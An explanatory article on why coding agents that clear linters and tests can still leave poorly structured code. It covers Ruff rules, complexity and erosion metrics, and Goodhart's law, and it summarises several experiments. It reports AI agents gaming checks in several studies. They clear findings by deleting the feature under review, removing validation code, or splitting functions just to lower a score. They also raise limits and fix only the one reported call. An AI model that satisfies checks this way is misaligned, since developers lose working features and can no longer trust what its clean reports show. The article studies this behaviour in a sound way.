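# Can coding agents that run linters and tests still produce poorly structured code?

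## Linters, coding agents and the structure of code

A coding agent, such as Claude Code, OpenAI Codex or GitHub Copilot, is a language model that repeatedly calls tools to read and edit files, run commands such as tests, or look up documentation, until it judges a programming task done or meets a stopping condition. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) calls this an "agentic loop". Agents can also run checking programs that human programmers used long before agents existed. One of these is the linter, which reads source code without running it and reports breaches of a fixed list of rules.

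A coding agent can keep editing until its linters and tests report no problems, but this does not show that the code is organised well enough for the next person to change it easily.

### One pass through the tool loop

Suppose a developer has an online shop that runs on a Python program, and asks an agent to make it refuse any order containing a parcel over the carrier's weight limit. The agent searches the project, opens the file that handles orders, and adds this function along with a few lines that call it:

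```python
def first_heavy(parcels, limit):
    for parcel in parcels:
        if parcel.weight > limit:
            return parcel
    return None
```

It then runs the linter. With Ruff, a linter for Python, the command is `ruff check`, and the report gives a rule code and a location for each finding. The only finding here is that the agent imported Python's `math` module and never used it, so the agent deletes the import. Next it runs a type checker, which reports that `limit` is text (the program reads it from a settings file) while `parcel.weight` is a number. The agent adds a conversion. Then it runs the project's tests, and one fails because the program charges the customer's card before it refuses the order. The agent moves the weight check ahead of the payment. Since that edit could have introduced a new fault, it runs all three tools again, gets no findings, and stops. This cycle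 of editing, checking and reading the report is called the tool loop.

Formatters, linters, type checkers and tests check different things. A formatter, which many projects also run, deals only with layout. *Configuring Ruff*, from the manual by Ruff's developer, Astral, lists the formatter's defaults as double quotes, indentation with spaces and a line length of 88 characters. A linter looks for the patterns its rules describe, mostly within one file at a time. A type checker traces what kind of data each part of the program handles and reports mismatches. *Rules* (2025), in the documentation for Astral's type checker, ty, gives the example `4()`, which tries to call a number as if it were a function and would crash when the program ran. Linting, type checking and security scanning are all static analysis, because none of them runs the code. Tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare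 the results with the expected ones, so they cover behaviour only on those inputs.

*LLMLOOP* (Ravi, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop for Java in which a surrounding program, not the model, runs the checks in a fixed order. The program compiles the model's code, runs the tests supplied with the task, and then runs PMD, a static analysis tool with more than 400 built-in rules. After each check, it sends the findings back to the model for repair. The PMD stage repeats until no violations remain or it reaches a retry limit, which was five in the experiment, so the loop can end with violations still in the code.

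A suppression, which is a comment or setting that tells a checker to ignore a finding, can also remove a finding from the report without changing the code. In Ruff, the comment `# noqa: F401` at the end of a line silences rule F401 on that line. Astral's *The Ruff Linter* describes other comments that silence a rule for a block or a whole file, and project settings that silence it everywhere. The `--add-noqa` option adds a suppression to every failing line at once, which Astral recommends for teams introducing Ruff to an existing codebase. Suppressions are sometimes justified, because rules produce false alarms. Astral tells users to think twice before silencing a rule that catches outright errors, but to feel comfortable silencing stylistic ones. To measure the code itself, users can run Ruff with `--ignore-noqa`, which brings back the findings hidden by `noqa` comments.

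### Structure, maintainability and complexity

Structure is how code is divided into functions and modules (in Python, a module is usually one file), how these depend on each other, and how much of the code is repeated. Maintainability is how easily someone can understand, correct and extend the code later. A program can measure parts of structure directly from the code. Maintainability concerns future work, so researchers have to estimate it from structure or expert opinion, or give someone a change to make and observe how easily they make it.

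Duplication means that the same logic is in more than one place. If the shop's file for printing shipping labels already had a function for finding overweight parcels, the agent's new function duplicates it. When the carrier changes its rule, somebody has to find and edit both functions, and may find only one.

Coupling is the degree to which one module depends on the details of another. If the order code reads the parcels table in the database directly, renaming a column breaks the order code. Some coupling is unavoidable, because the parts of a program have to use each other. A layering rule limits coupling by specifying which modules may import which. For example, code that draws web pages may not import code that accesses the database. A linter can enforce this once the project has written the boundary down. Rattle, a linter for Python, has a rule against imports across a forbidden boundary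 and another that caps line counts. Both belong to a group of policy rules that a project must switch on.

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function. According to Astral's *complex-structure (C901)*, the page for the Ruff rule that limits it, it equals the number of decision points plus one. A decision point is a place where the program can go two or more ways. The five-line function above has two, so its complexity is 3. At the `for` line, the program either takes another parcel or finds none left, and at the `if` line, it either finds the parcel too heavy or does not.

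Cyclomatic complexity goes back to a 1976 paper by T. J. McCabe, which the manual for pyscn, a Python code analyser, cites on its page *high cyclomatic complexity*. McCabe also proposed a limit of 10, according to *too-complex (S901)*, the equivalent page for the Fortran linter Fortitude. Limits vary in practice. pyscn's checking command defaults to 10, while the *complexity* rule in ESLint, a leading JavaScript linter, defaults to 20. A configuration file in Mozilla's Firefox code sets the ESLint rule to 44, with a comment that marks the setting for removal. A function with a complexity of 15 would fail pyscn's default limit but pass the other two. Some benchmarks combine complexity with function size into a score called erosion, the share of a codebase's complexity that lies in functions above 10.

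Complexity is a rough guide to the quality of even a single function. A related Ruff rule allows 12 branches per function, and the example in Astral's *too-many-branches (PLR0912)* is a function that uses a long chain of conditions to return a country's capital. The function is easy to read, although a lookup table would be shorter. Astral's *too-many-statements (PLR0915)* describes another rule, which allows 50 statements. All these limits apply to one function at a time, and none of them detects duplication or coupling.

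### Which rules are on by default

A clean linter report means the code breaks none of the enabled rules, except any that someone has suppressed. Which rules are enabled depends on the tool, its version and its settings. Linters for the same language differ considerably. In an older comparison of two Python linters, Astral counted over 700 rules in Ruff and about 409 in Pylint, with at least 172 in common.

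In July 2026, Astral released version 0.16 of its linter Ruff, which raised the number of rules that run by default from 59 to 413, out of 968. In his note *Ruff v0.16.0*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that his projects' automatic checks all began to fail two days after the release, because the projects installed the newest version of Ruff and their code broke the new default rules.

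Two rules show what the default set is like. F401 reports an import that the file never uses, as in the shop example. It was in the old default set and is not among the 18 old rules that Astral's *Release Notes* (2026) listed for removal when the larger set was first tried out in February. B006 reports a function parameter whose default value can be modified, such as an empty list. Python creates that list once and reuses it on every call, so items from one customer's basket can turn up in the next customer's. Ruff's new rule categories, still in preview, place B006 under "suspicious", one of the five categories that make up the default set.

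According to an early edition of Astral's *Configuring Ruff*, Ruff leaves C901, the rule that limits the number of paths through a function, off by default. The default selection that stood until July 2026 contained no complexity rules either, so a study that ran Ruff on its default settings before then did not check complexity. It is less clear whether later versions do. "Complexity" is now one of the five default categories, but Astral uses the word there for code that could be written more simply without changing what it does. C901 is not among the highlights of the new set listed in the July announcement. Anyone relying on a default run of a recent version can check whether C901 is active by printing the active rules with `--show-settings`.

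In the source code of ESLint, a JavaScript linter, the complexity rule is marked as not recommended, which means that it isn't in the standard starter set and a project has to add it.

### How linters came to be part of agents

SWE-agent, a 2024 research system, automatically ran a linter whenever the model edited a file and rejected edits that introduced syntax errors. This kept the model from building on a broken file, but had no bearing on how the code was organised. The linter was part of a purpose-built interface between the model and the computer. Monperrus credits that interface with a large improvement on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems reported in open-source Python projects. GPT-4 with a simple search step had solved about 1.7% of the tasks, and SWE-agent solved about 12.5%. By late 2025 the best agents solved more than 70%.

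Current coding agents offer a more general mechanism called hooks. A hook is a command that the developer sets up once and that runs automatically at a fixed point, such as after every file edit. A developer can use hooks to run a linter, a type checker or a test suite, and the agent gets the findings even if it would not have run the tools itself.

Some people now want to rely much more on such reports. Monperrus argues that routine work no longer needs human code review, in which a colleague reads each change before it is merged. An independent agent would review the code instead, and the sign-off would consist of test coverage, security scans, style reports and a record of the agent's reasoning. Humans would still handle high-risk changes and new architectural decisions. Yet the same paper cites research at Microsoft which found that human review seldom catches deep bugs and is mainly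 valuable for spreading knowledge and improving maintainability. If that is right, a team that drops human review loses a check on structure, and linter and test reports will replace it only to the extent that they measure structure.

### Two separate measurements

To answer this question, a study has to measure both whether an agent's code passes the linter and whether it is poorly structured. Counting lint findings in the code shows only how well the agent clears them. Finding tangled functions and duplicated logic shows that agents can write poor code, but it isn't evidence about linters if nobody ran one or if the agent ignored the results.

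Ravi and colleagues tested their Java loop, which includes the checker PMD, on 164 short problems with GPT-4o-mini, a small model by current standards. The share of problems solved in a single attempt rose from 71.65% with no loop to 80.85% with every stage running, but the PMD stage raised it only from 79.51% to 79.57%. These percentages count programs that passed a set of hidden tests. Ravi and colleagues don't report how many PMD violations remained at the end or how well organised the programs were. Each problem also asks for little more than one function, which leaves little room for poor structure.

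The two measurements can also overlap, depending on the rules. If a project turns on C901 with a limit of 10 and allows no suppressions, a clean report means that no function's complexity exceeds 10, so an evaluator who scores the code by the same limit will find nothing. The code may still have problems with duplication or coupling, which C901 does not check. ESLint's recommended set does not check function complexity either. Direct evidence that clean code can be poorly structured therefore requires code that passes a linter with known rules, without suppressions, but scores badly on some aspect of structure that those rules do not cover.

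## Why a clean linter report leaves structure open

Linter rules mostly concern individual functions and files, as Birgitta Böckeler notes in *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), her account of rebuilding an internal analytics dashboard with coding agents and a range of checking tools.

In the tool loop, the agent edits the code until the linter reports no findings. Many programs meet that condition, some well organised and some badly organised, so an agent that arrives at a badly organised one gets no signal from the linter to keep editing.

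It is easy to make a program's structure worse while keeping its linter report clean and its tests passing. Suppose someone copies a function into a new file under another name, along with the imports it needs, and changes one caller to use the copy. A linter that examines one file at a time finds nothing wrong with the copy, because it found nothing wrong with the original. The tests still pass because the program behaves as before. Repeating this ten times leaves eleven versions of the function to keep in sync, and the linter still reports no problems.

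This proves that code can pass the linter and still be poorly structured whenever the rules leave some part of structure unchecked. It does not show how often this happens, which can only be determined by measurement. The agent's choice among programs that pass also depends on the model's training, the developer's instructions and the project's existing code, and these may lead it to a well-organised program without help from the linter.

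The argument applies equally to human programmers. But *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (Böckeler, 2026) argues that people have other restraints that agents lack, such as their dislike of a 300-line function and the knowledge that their name is on the change. If she is right, the rules matter more when an agent writes the code, though a model may have picked up some of the same habits from the code in its training data.

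### Four ways to clear a finding

Suppose the online shop has a function that prints shipping labels. The project has switched on PLR0913, a Ruff rule that limits the number of parameters, and set the limit to five. This function has six:

```python
def print_label(name, street, city, postcode, country, gift_note):
    ...
```

The agent can repair the cause. Five of the values make up an address, so it groups them into one object, which the invoice code can use too:

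```python
def print_label(address, gift_note):
    ...
```

It can also rearrange the code so that the rule no longer fires. PLR0913 counts only individually named parameters, and a catch-all parameter escapes it:

```python
def print_label(*details):
    ...
```

The function still needs the same six values in the same order, but a reader can no longer see what they are, and a type checker can no longer report a missing one.

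Another option is to suppress the finding:

```python
def print_label(name, street, city, postcode, country, gift_note):  # noqa: PLR0913
    ...
```

Raising the limit to six in the project's settings would clear the finding as well, and would loosen the rule for every other function.

Finally, the agent can delete the offending code, here the gift note, and remove it from every call:

```python
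def print_label(name, street, city, postcode, country):
    ...
```

The shop then stops printing gift notes. The tests reveal this only if one of them prints a label with a note on it.

Repair is the best choice here, but deletion is right for an unused import and suppression is right for a false alarm. *CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) describes a false alarm in a Java project. SonarQube, a static analysis tool, reported that a class never used one of its private fields, and the rule's documentation recommends removing such fields. However, a library generated the class's constructor from its fields, so removing this one would have broken the program. False alarms are common. The paper's agent classified 30.4% of 1,000 SonarQube warnings as false positives. When Joos and colleagues checked 291 warnings by hand, they agreed with 91.8% of the agent's classifications.

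Choosing a repair can also require knowledge of code far from the finding. In another example from Joos and colleagues, SonarQube flagged a field that any other class could change. The documentation suggests either hiding the field behind access functions or making it constant. Making it constant works only if no other code needs to change the value, so the agent has to search the project before it decides. CodeCureAgent accepts a change if the project builds, the warning is gone, no new warnings appear, and the tests pass. A change like `*details` could meet all these conditions.

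Teams can restrict suppressions, though not completely. Abramov (2025), in *Suppressions of Suppressions*, describes a lint rule at Facebook that reported attempts to suppress certain other rules. Programmers could suppress that rule too, so code reviewers had to catch those cases. Böckeler was more permissive and let her agent raise a limit slightly where it judged refactoring unnecessary or impossible. A raised limit has the advantage that the rule fires again if the code gets worse. The complexity limit was the only one the agent raised often, although the agent suggested good refactorings when she pressed it. She later found that she had given it no guidance for this rule, so it had no instruction to raise the limit only in rare cases.

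### How splitting a function changes the erosion score

Rearranging code can also improve a score that is meant to measure structure directly. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, introduced the erosion score for a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own code. It gives each function a weight:

```text
weight  = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = total weight of functions with complexity above 10
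          ÷ total weight of all functions
```

The square root keeps long functions from dominating the score, so complexity counts for more than length. The cutoff of 10 comes from Radon, a code analysis tool. Orlanski and colleagues also tried cutoffs of 8 and 12, and versions that ignored length or counted it in full. In all nine combinations, erosion correlated positively with the cost of the next stage of a task and almost not at all with whether the agent passed it.

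Suppose the shop's program has three functions. The largest, `checkout`, has a complexity of 14 and 49 lines, which gives it a weight of 14 × 7 = 98. The other two have weights of 12 and 20. Only `checkout` is above the cutoff, so erosion is 98/130, or 0.75. The agent then moves parts of `checkout` into two new functions, known as helpers:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Weight | Decision points |
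|---|---|---|---|---|
| `checkout` before the split | 14 | 49 | 98 | 13 |
| `checkout` after the split | 6 | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| First helper | 5 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| Second helper | 5 | 16 | 20 | 4 |

No function is now above the cutoff, so erosion is 0. But the program still has 13 decision points (5 + 4 + 4) and makes exactly the same choices as before, in eight more lines. Moving only four decision points into one helper would have been enough, because `checkout` would then have a complexity of 10, which doesn't count towards erosion.

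*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) detects such splits by measuring the code again as if every function with only one caller were still written inside that caller. In the shop example, this brings erosion back to 0.75.

That doesn't make the split useless. Whether it helps a reader depends on where the agent divides the function. The calls to the two helpers might look like this:

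```python
total = price_order(order)
charge_card(order.customer, total)
```

Or they might look like this:

```python
state = checkout_part_2(order, state)
state = checkout_part_3(order, state)
```

With `price_order` and `charge_card`, a reader can follow `checkout` from the names and open only the function that needs changing. A test can also check the price of an order without charging a card. The numbered parts each depend on what earlier code left in `state`, so the reader still has to read everything in order, now while jumping between functions. Both versions can have the same complexities and an erosion of 0. Moving the helpers' code back into `checkout` doesn't distinguish the two versions either, since erosion returns to 0.75 in both cases.

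Someone has to read the code to tell whether it was split into meaningful parts or arbitrary ones. Chapados and colleagues gave agents complexity reports as the agents worked, then reviewed 20 of the largest drops in erosion by hand. They found that 17 came from dividing the code into named, testable concepts. Their messages had also told the agents not to create arbitrary one-line wrappers or meaningless helpers, so a complexity limit without that instruction might produce worse splits.

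Böckeler's results were mixed. Limits on file and function length led her agent to do a good deal of useful restructuring. But in the part of the dashboard that draws the web pages, the agent created a growing chain of ever smaller components that took more and more parameters just to pass values along.

Some complex functions have too many decision points, and splitting them into smaller functions only moves those points elsewhere. In one SlopCodeBench task, an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a command-line program called forge. Over eight stages, its main function grew from 38 lines to 240, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The function handled seven options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches. Moving each pair into its own function would have lowered the erosion score but kept all seven copies. A single shared function that took the option's name as a parameter would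 have removed the repetition. The erosion score does not measure repetition, which Orlanski and colleagues include in a separate score.

### Goodhart's law

The split that lowers a score without helping the reader is an example of Goodhart's law, often summarised as saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, first published in 1975, Goodhart (1984) examined the troubled results of a change in British monetary policy and observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down when someone relies on it for control.

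In this case, the regularity is that functions with high complexity tend to be hard to follow. It comes from code whose programmers were mostly not trying to keep the number low. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, taken from earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant. Three of them fit the complexity limit well:

- In the causal form, someone changes the measure without changing what made it informative. Numbered parts of `checkout` lower the complexity of each function but leave the reader just as much to untangle.
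- The regressional form needs only an imperfect correlation. Some functions with low complexity are hard to read anyway, so choosing code by its complexity will select some of those.
- In the extremal form, heavy optimisation produces cases unlike those in which people observed the correlation. A program made up of hundreds of three-line functions has very low complexity everywhere, but experience with ordinary code says little about how readable it is.

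In the fourth, adversarial form, someone exploits the measure for their own goal. None of the examples above requires this, because an agent that is only trying to clear its linter report can produce all of them.

Goodhart's law explains only some of the poor structure that a clean report can hide. If no enabled rule measures complexity or duplication, the agent has no incentive to distort those measures, and poor structure goes unreported. The law becomes relevant when a project adds rules about structure. Even then, it describes only a tendency, and a complexity limit can still improve code, as most of the splits that Chapados and colleagues reviewed suggest.

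Rodriguez (2026), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay*, applies the law to agents that try to improve a quality score. He warns that an agent could improve the complexity score by splitting functions excessively, which would make the code harder to read. The example is hypothetical, since his experiments were about scheduling meetings. He recommends using several independent measures, adding checks to detect gaming, and testing whether people also judge code with better scores to be better.

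### What a stricter linter can cover

The problem lies partly in the choice of rules. If a project's linter ignores structure, the project can switch on rules that limit complexity, length and the number of parameters. A clone detector, which searches for repeated code, would find the copied functions in the example at the start of this section.

Rules can also cover how modules depend on each other. Böckeler used the tool dependency-cruiser to enforce layers in her dashboard. Under one rule, code in the `clients` folder, which fetches data from outside services, could not import from the `services` folder, which coordinates the work. The agent broke the layering rules a few times and corrected itself after reading the reports. Böckeler also needed a rule requiring every new file to go into a planned folder, because otherwise the agent could create a folder that no layering rule covered.

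A project can automate many of its structural checks. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that spent five months building a product in which the coding agent Codex wrote every line. According to *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, the team enforces a layered architecture with custom linters and structural tests.

Each added rule excludes some badly organised programs, but some properties are hard to write as rules. One is the reuse of existing code. The shop already has `first_heavy`, the five-line function that returns the first overweight parcel. An agent that doesn't know about it might write this instead:

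```python
heavy = next((p for p in parcels if p.weight > limit), None)
```

This function does the same job as `first_heavy` but shares little text with it, so a tool that looks for similar code is unlikely to match them. Alan Turing's work on computability implies that no program can decide, for every pair of functions, whether they always give the same result. A tool can still find many duplicates, for example by running both functions on the same inputs, but it can't guarantee to find them all.

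Something similar happened in Böckeler's dashboard. Two pages shared code for requesting data from the server. When the agent added a third page, it wrote its own version of that code. Böckeler learned of this from a language model she had asked to review the design, after she had set up her linter and dependency rules.

Choosing the right abstraction is also hard to reduce to a rule, because it depends on what is likely to change. The same review found that three files handling requests to the server were almost identical. Changing how the server logs errors would mean editing all three, which is a reason to combine them. Yet Böckeler thought it fair enough that the agent had not done so, as she had only just added the third. If the three kinds of request later need different treatment, combining the files now would create work. A clone detector can report the repetition, but deciding whether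 to remove it requires a judgement about how the program will change.

Coupling raises the same difficulty. Böckeler had an agent count the imports and calls between files, then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to find design problems from those counts. Claude criticised a module she had deliberately created to set up all the others, and a data definition that two halves of the program shared on purpose. A limit on the number of imports would have flagged both. The review of the code itself found that both served a purpose. It also found login code inside the set-up module, where a programmer adding a new feature could easily miss it.

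A team could put such a reviewer in the agent's loop alongside the linter. The agent would then get feedback on properties that no fixed rule describes, but a clean result would mean less than a clean linter report. Böckeler's second run of the design review found a problem that the first had missed.

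## Experiments that feed linter and rule-checker findings to agents

Language models can clear most of the linter findings they receive. In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025) gave 470 short Python tasks to GPT-4o and returned findings from Pylint, a linter, and Bandit, a security scanner. A program marked each finding at the line it concerned, and the model rewrote the code. The program kept the new version only if it scored at least as well as the old one. Code that failed a test scored minus infinity. Otherwise, each security finding subtracted 10 to 30 points and each Pylint message subtracted 3. This repeated for up to ten rounds.

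With the best settings, the share of programs with a security finding fell from 45% to 13%. The share that broke Pylint's readability conventions, such as its naming and documentation rules, fell from 86% to 11%. Functional problems changed much less. The share with a Pylint error message fell from about 21% to 14%, and the share that passed the tests rose from 37% to 47%. Blyth and colleagues chose GPT-4o for its performance in September 2024, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models.

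The paper describes one finding as resolved even though the fix broke the code. GPT-4o had written a function that counts the rows in a database table, and the scanner warned that the function inserted the table's name directly into the query, which an attacker might exploit. The model's revision used the query `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?` and supplied the name separately. Placeholders are the standard fix for values, but SQLite does not accept one for a table name, so the revised function always prints an error and returns nothing.

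Pylint also has some rules about structure, and the loop did not reduce violations of all of them. Only three kinds of finding became more common over the experiment, and one was "too many branches". Some repairs may cause this directly. For example, Pylint flags a single handler that catches every error, and replacing it with several specific handlers adds branches.

### Scoring code with the tool that gave the feedback

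Pylint and Bandit supplied both the feedback and the scores in this experiment, so the result is partly circular and mainly shows how well the model clears their findings. The program also discarded most revisions with a worse count, which accounts for some of the improvement.

Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, ran a similar loop on four newer models and also scored the code on cognitive complexity, a measure withheld from the models. Cognitive complexity estimates how hard a function is to follow and counts nested conditions and loops more heavily. The loop returned up to three findings per round, and each model had four calls in total. The table compares the loop's results with those of a single attempt at the same tasks.

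| Model | Issues per 1,000 lines, single attempt | Issues per 1,000 lines, with loop | Cognitive complexity, single attempt | Cognitive complexity, with loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.2 | 11.3 | 10.7 | 9.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.5 | 10.2 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 28.9 | 10.8 | 9.7 | 9.4 |

The number of maintainability issues, which includes Pylint's reports, fell by more than 60% for every model. Average complexity rose slightly for Claude Opus 5.5 and fell by 3% to 9% for the others. Both measures come from the same programs, so this is good evidence that a model can remove most linter findings while leaving its functions about as complex as before. It doesn't show that the code was badly structured, because the tasks were short and average complexity was moderate.

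Kadam also tried a simpler use of the same four calls. The model wrote four independent solutions, and a program kept the one with the fewest weighted findings among those that passed the visible tests. The loop left fewer issues than this method, but a language-model judge rated the loop's code lower for readability and maintainability for all four models.

Human review of the fixes is another measure that the loop doesn't optimise. *WhatsCode* (Mao, Kapus et al., 2025) describes a system at WhatsApp that sent lint findings to a language model in 2024. The system submitted a fix for human review only after it had passed the linter, the compiler and a limited set of tests. For a rule against an unsafe library in the Erlang language, the system generated 632 changes. Reviewers accepted 252 as they were, edited 312 before accepting them, and abandoned 68, of which 52 contained code "beyond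 saving". The edits were mostly minor, such as changes to names and formatting. Across 11 kinds of finding, the share of AI-written changes merged without human edits ranged from 9% to 100%. That range partly reflects how the company assigned reviewers, since code owners often ignored changes that a dedicated team would have handled.

Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, measured the circularity directly, in the case of security. They ran Semgrep, a scanner that matches code against patterns, each time a model completed a line. When Semgrep raised an alert, their program deleted the flagged code, added the alert either to the prompt or to the code as a comment, and let the model continue. They compared both methods with older ones that repair a finished program, using three models and three sets of Python tasks.

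One set was built from tasks whose solutions tend to trigger alerts. In all 12 comparisons on this set, analyser-guided code had a significantly higher share of working programs with no alerts than unguided code, by 12 to 48 percentage points. When a language-model judge assessed security instead, only 2 of the 12 comparisons showed a significant gain in programs that were both working and secure. The judge is an imperfect standard. Two human experts agreed with each other on 66% of a sample of 50 programs, and the judge agreed with each of them on slightly more.

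Both significant gains came from DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the most capable of the three models. Putting the alert in the prompt raised its share of working and secure programs from 52.5% to 64.4%. An older repair loop raised it to 66.2% but generated almost ten times as much text as the unguided model. However, asking the model to criticise and revise its own code without an analyser raised the share to 63.5%.

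### Alerts that contradict the task

Models can also follow an alert when they should ignore it. In another of the three task sets, models had to write a web server that accepted connections from outside its container, a sealed environment for running a program, so the server had to listen on the address `0.0.0.0`. Semgrep has a rule against that address because it can expose a server unintentionally. The prompt told the models to follow a recommendation only if it did not conflict with the task, but they removed the required address in 79 of the 83 cases where the unguided program had worked.

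With DeepSeek, the share of working servers fell from 66% to 48%. The share that the researchers could attack also fell, from 32% to 22%, but partly because the attacks could no longer reach the servers. Lunghi and colleagues call this behaviour overcompliance, and it varied by rule. Many tasks called for web requests to addresses computed while the program ran, and when Semgrep flagged these requests, DeepSeek kept the behaviour in 53% of cases.

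The results also depended on the size of the repair. Replacing Python's standard XML parser with a safer equivalent is a local substitution, and guidance on that rule helped two of the three models on balance. Removing `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code, usually means restructuring the code around it. DeepSeek solved 64% of those cases and broke none, while the two older Qwen2.5 models broke about a third and solved almost none. Structural findings typically need larger repairs, so a weak model may do worse on them than on ordinary lint findings. However, these models generated single files and could not explore a project or run commands, so an agent might respond differently.

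The analysers also missed most of the insecure code in the third task set, flagging at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but failed a security test. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) found a similar gap when models revised the same code repeatedly. Static analysis measured a degradation rate of 4% to 11%, depending on the model, while a review by a language model found reliability losses at rates of 47% for DeepSeek-V3 and 43% for GPT-5-Nano. According to Kadam's review of the field, one reason is that static rules miss the removal of defensive code. Pattern-matching rules check only the code that is present, so they have nothing to match when a safety check is deleted.

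### Repairing violations of a project's own rules

*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) studied rules closer to structure, using a full coding agent on real projects. The study team prepared 30 pull requests (proposed sets of changes) for ten open-source projects in C++, Rust, Python, TypeScript and Java. Each added a small, plausible feature; five were correct, and the other 25 contained 31 planted defects. Some defects were visible in the code, such as a renamed function that other code still called by its old name. Others broke a convention, such as a ban on console output in service code, or an architectural rule, such as a ban on imports from the web layer into the data layer. A missing test for a new command also counted as an architectural violation.

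The agent was Claude Code, running three models: the small Claude Haiku 4.5, the medium Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the large Claude Fable 5.1. Each model attempted every pull request five times without checker findings, with instructions to review the changes against the project's conventions and structure and fix any problems. It made another five attempts with findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker configured with the project's rules. Each finding gave the location of the violation and the goal of the repair, but not the fix itself. If findings remained after the first attempt, the agent could try once more.

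A separate scoring program counted a run as repaired only if every planted defect was gone and every non-test file the pull request had added still contained code. The team then built the repaired projects and inspected the changes for missing features. The table gives the share of the 125 runs per model and condition that passed all these checks.

| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with findings |
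|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% |

Most of the benefit came from telling the agent about rules that it could not see in the code. Without findings, the models repaired the defect in 14 or 15 of 15 runs where it was visible, before the build check was applied. For architectural rules, they repaired the defect in 5 to 19 of 45 runs without findings and in 35 to 45 with them. The medium model with findings did much better than the largest model without them, at about a fifth of the cost per change.

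A general review by another AI system, GitHub Copilot, was much less useful. Copilot had access to the repository but no custom instructions about the project's rules, and its comments did not significantly change the repair rate of either Haiku or Sonnet. It might have done better with such instructions, but the study did not test this.

On the correct pull requests, agents without the checker made unnecessary code edits in 64% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, and Fable deleted the new feature in 5 of its 25 runs. Agents with the checker, which reported nothing to fix, never changed the code. The checker may not explain the whole difference, because the agents without it were told to look for problems, while those with it were told only to fix the reported ones.

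### Deleting the feature to remove the defect

Deletion, one of the four ways to clear a finding, was common in this experiment. The planted defect was often in a file that the pull request had added, so an agent could remove the defect by deleting the file. Fable did this or something equivalent, such as emptying the file, in 44 of its 125 runs alone. Checking only whether the defect was gone would have given Fable a success rate of 80%, but only 45% of the runs kept the feature.

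CodeAssure includes a deletion check, which reports the removal of any file that the pull request added. This gives the agent a reason to restore the feature and repair it. To find out how much the check contributed, Wynter repeated the runs with only this check switched off. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent removed the feature, again out of 125.

| Model | Alone | Findings, deletion check off | Findings, deletion check on |
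|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

Findings about rules did not reduce deletion by Haiku or Sonnet until the checker also reported the deletion. With that check on, the share of runs with a working repair was 15 percentage points higher for Haiku and 21 points higher for Sonnet. Fable's 8-point gain could be due to chance, partly because some of the code it rewrote did not compile.

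The check only detects the deletion of whole files, but agents also deleted features inside files they kept. In two Python pull requests, code that defined a data format broke the project's layering rule by importing a function from the service layer. The new feature used that function to validate the data. In 21 runs across all the conditions, the agent satisfied the rule by deleting the validation without moving it elsewhere. Neither the deletion check nor the first round of scoring caught the loss, because the import was gone and the file was still there.

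### What free analysis tools found in the same code

Wynter also ran nine free analysis tools on the pull requests, with default or standard settings and no project-specific rules. A tool got credit for a finding within three lines of a planted defect, or anywhere in the file if the defect was a missing test. The team checked each match by hand.

| Tool | Defects in languages it covers | Detected |
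|---|---|---|
| Rust build with Clippy | 10 | 6 |
| Semgrep | 31 | 2 |
| Pylint | 7 | 1 |
| SonarQube Community | 9 | 1 |
| Ruff | 7 | 0 |
| ESLint | 1 | 0 |
| clang-tidy | 12 | 0 |
| cppcheck | 12 | 0 |
| PMD | 1 | 0 |
| All nine together | 31 | 8 |

Together the tools found 8 of the 31 defects, some of them more than once. The Rust build, which runs the compiler and Clippy, Rust's linter, found 6. Three of those were forbidden dependencies between packages that happened to form a cycle, which Rust does not allow. The other eight tools found only 3 defects. The 23 that every tool missed were breaches of project conventions or layering rules, or new components without their required tests.

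This test comes close to directly measuring code that passes linters but breaks architectural rules. The tools examined the code that contained the violations, and most of the violations produced no finding. But the test counted findings near the defects, so it doesn't establish that each file had a clean report. Some of the 31 defects, such as forbidden console output, have little to do with structure. The study team planted the defects, so the test shows what default linters miss but not how often agents write such code.

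CodeAssure at least partly detected all 31, but it had been given each project's rules, including the types of rule the team planned to break. Wynter therefore presents the comparison as evidence that knowing a project's rules helps, not as proof that CodeAssure is the better analyser. Semgrep and SonarQube also accept custom rules, if someone writes them.

The repair rates need similar caution. Wynter is affiliated with the company that makes CodeAssure, and the same team built the checker and the scoring program. The team wrote the scoring criteria before any agent ran and published the outcome of every run, but outsiders can see the code changes only under a confidentiality agreement. The agents also could not compile code or run tests. This probably lowered the repair rates in Rust and C++, where 50 repairs that had passed the first round of scoring failed to compile. All the models came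 from one company, and real projects may have less complete rules than those in the study.

When a checker reports only part of a problem, an agent may fix only that part. One pull request added a required parameter to a shared function but left four existing calls without the new value, and CodeAssure reported only one of them. In four of five runs with findings, Haiku corrected that call and stopped, and the checker then reported nothing further. Without findings, Haiku repaired all four calls every time. Sonnet and Fable avoided the problem with or without findings by giving the parameter a default value, so every old call worked again. A capable model can therefore fix more than the checker reports, although the loop doesn't require it to.

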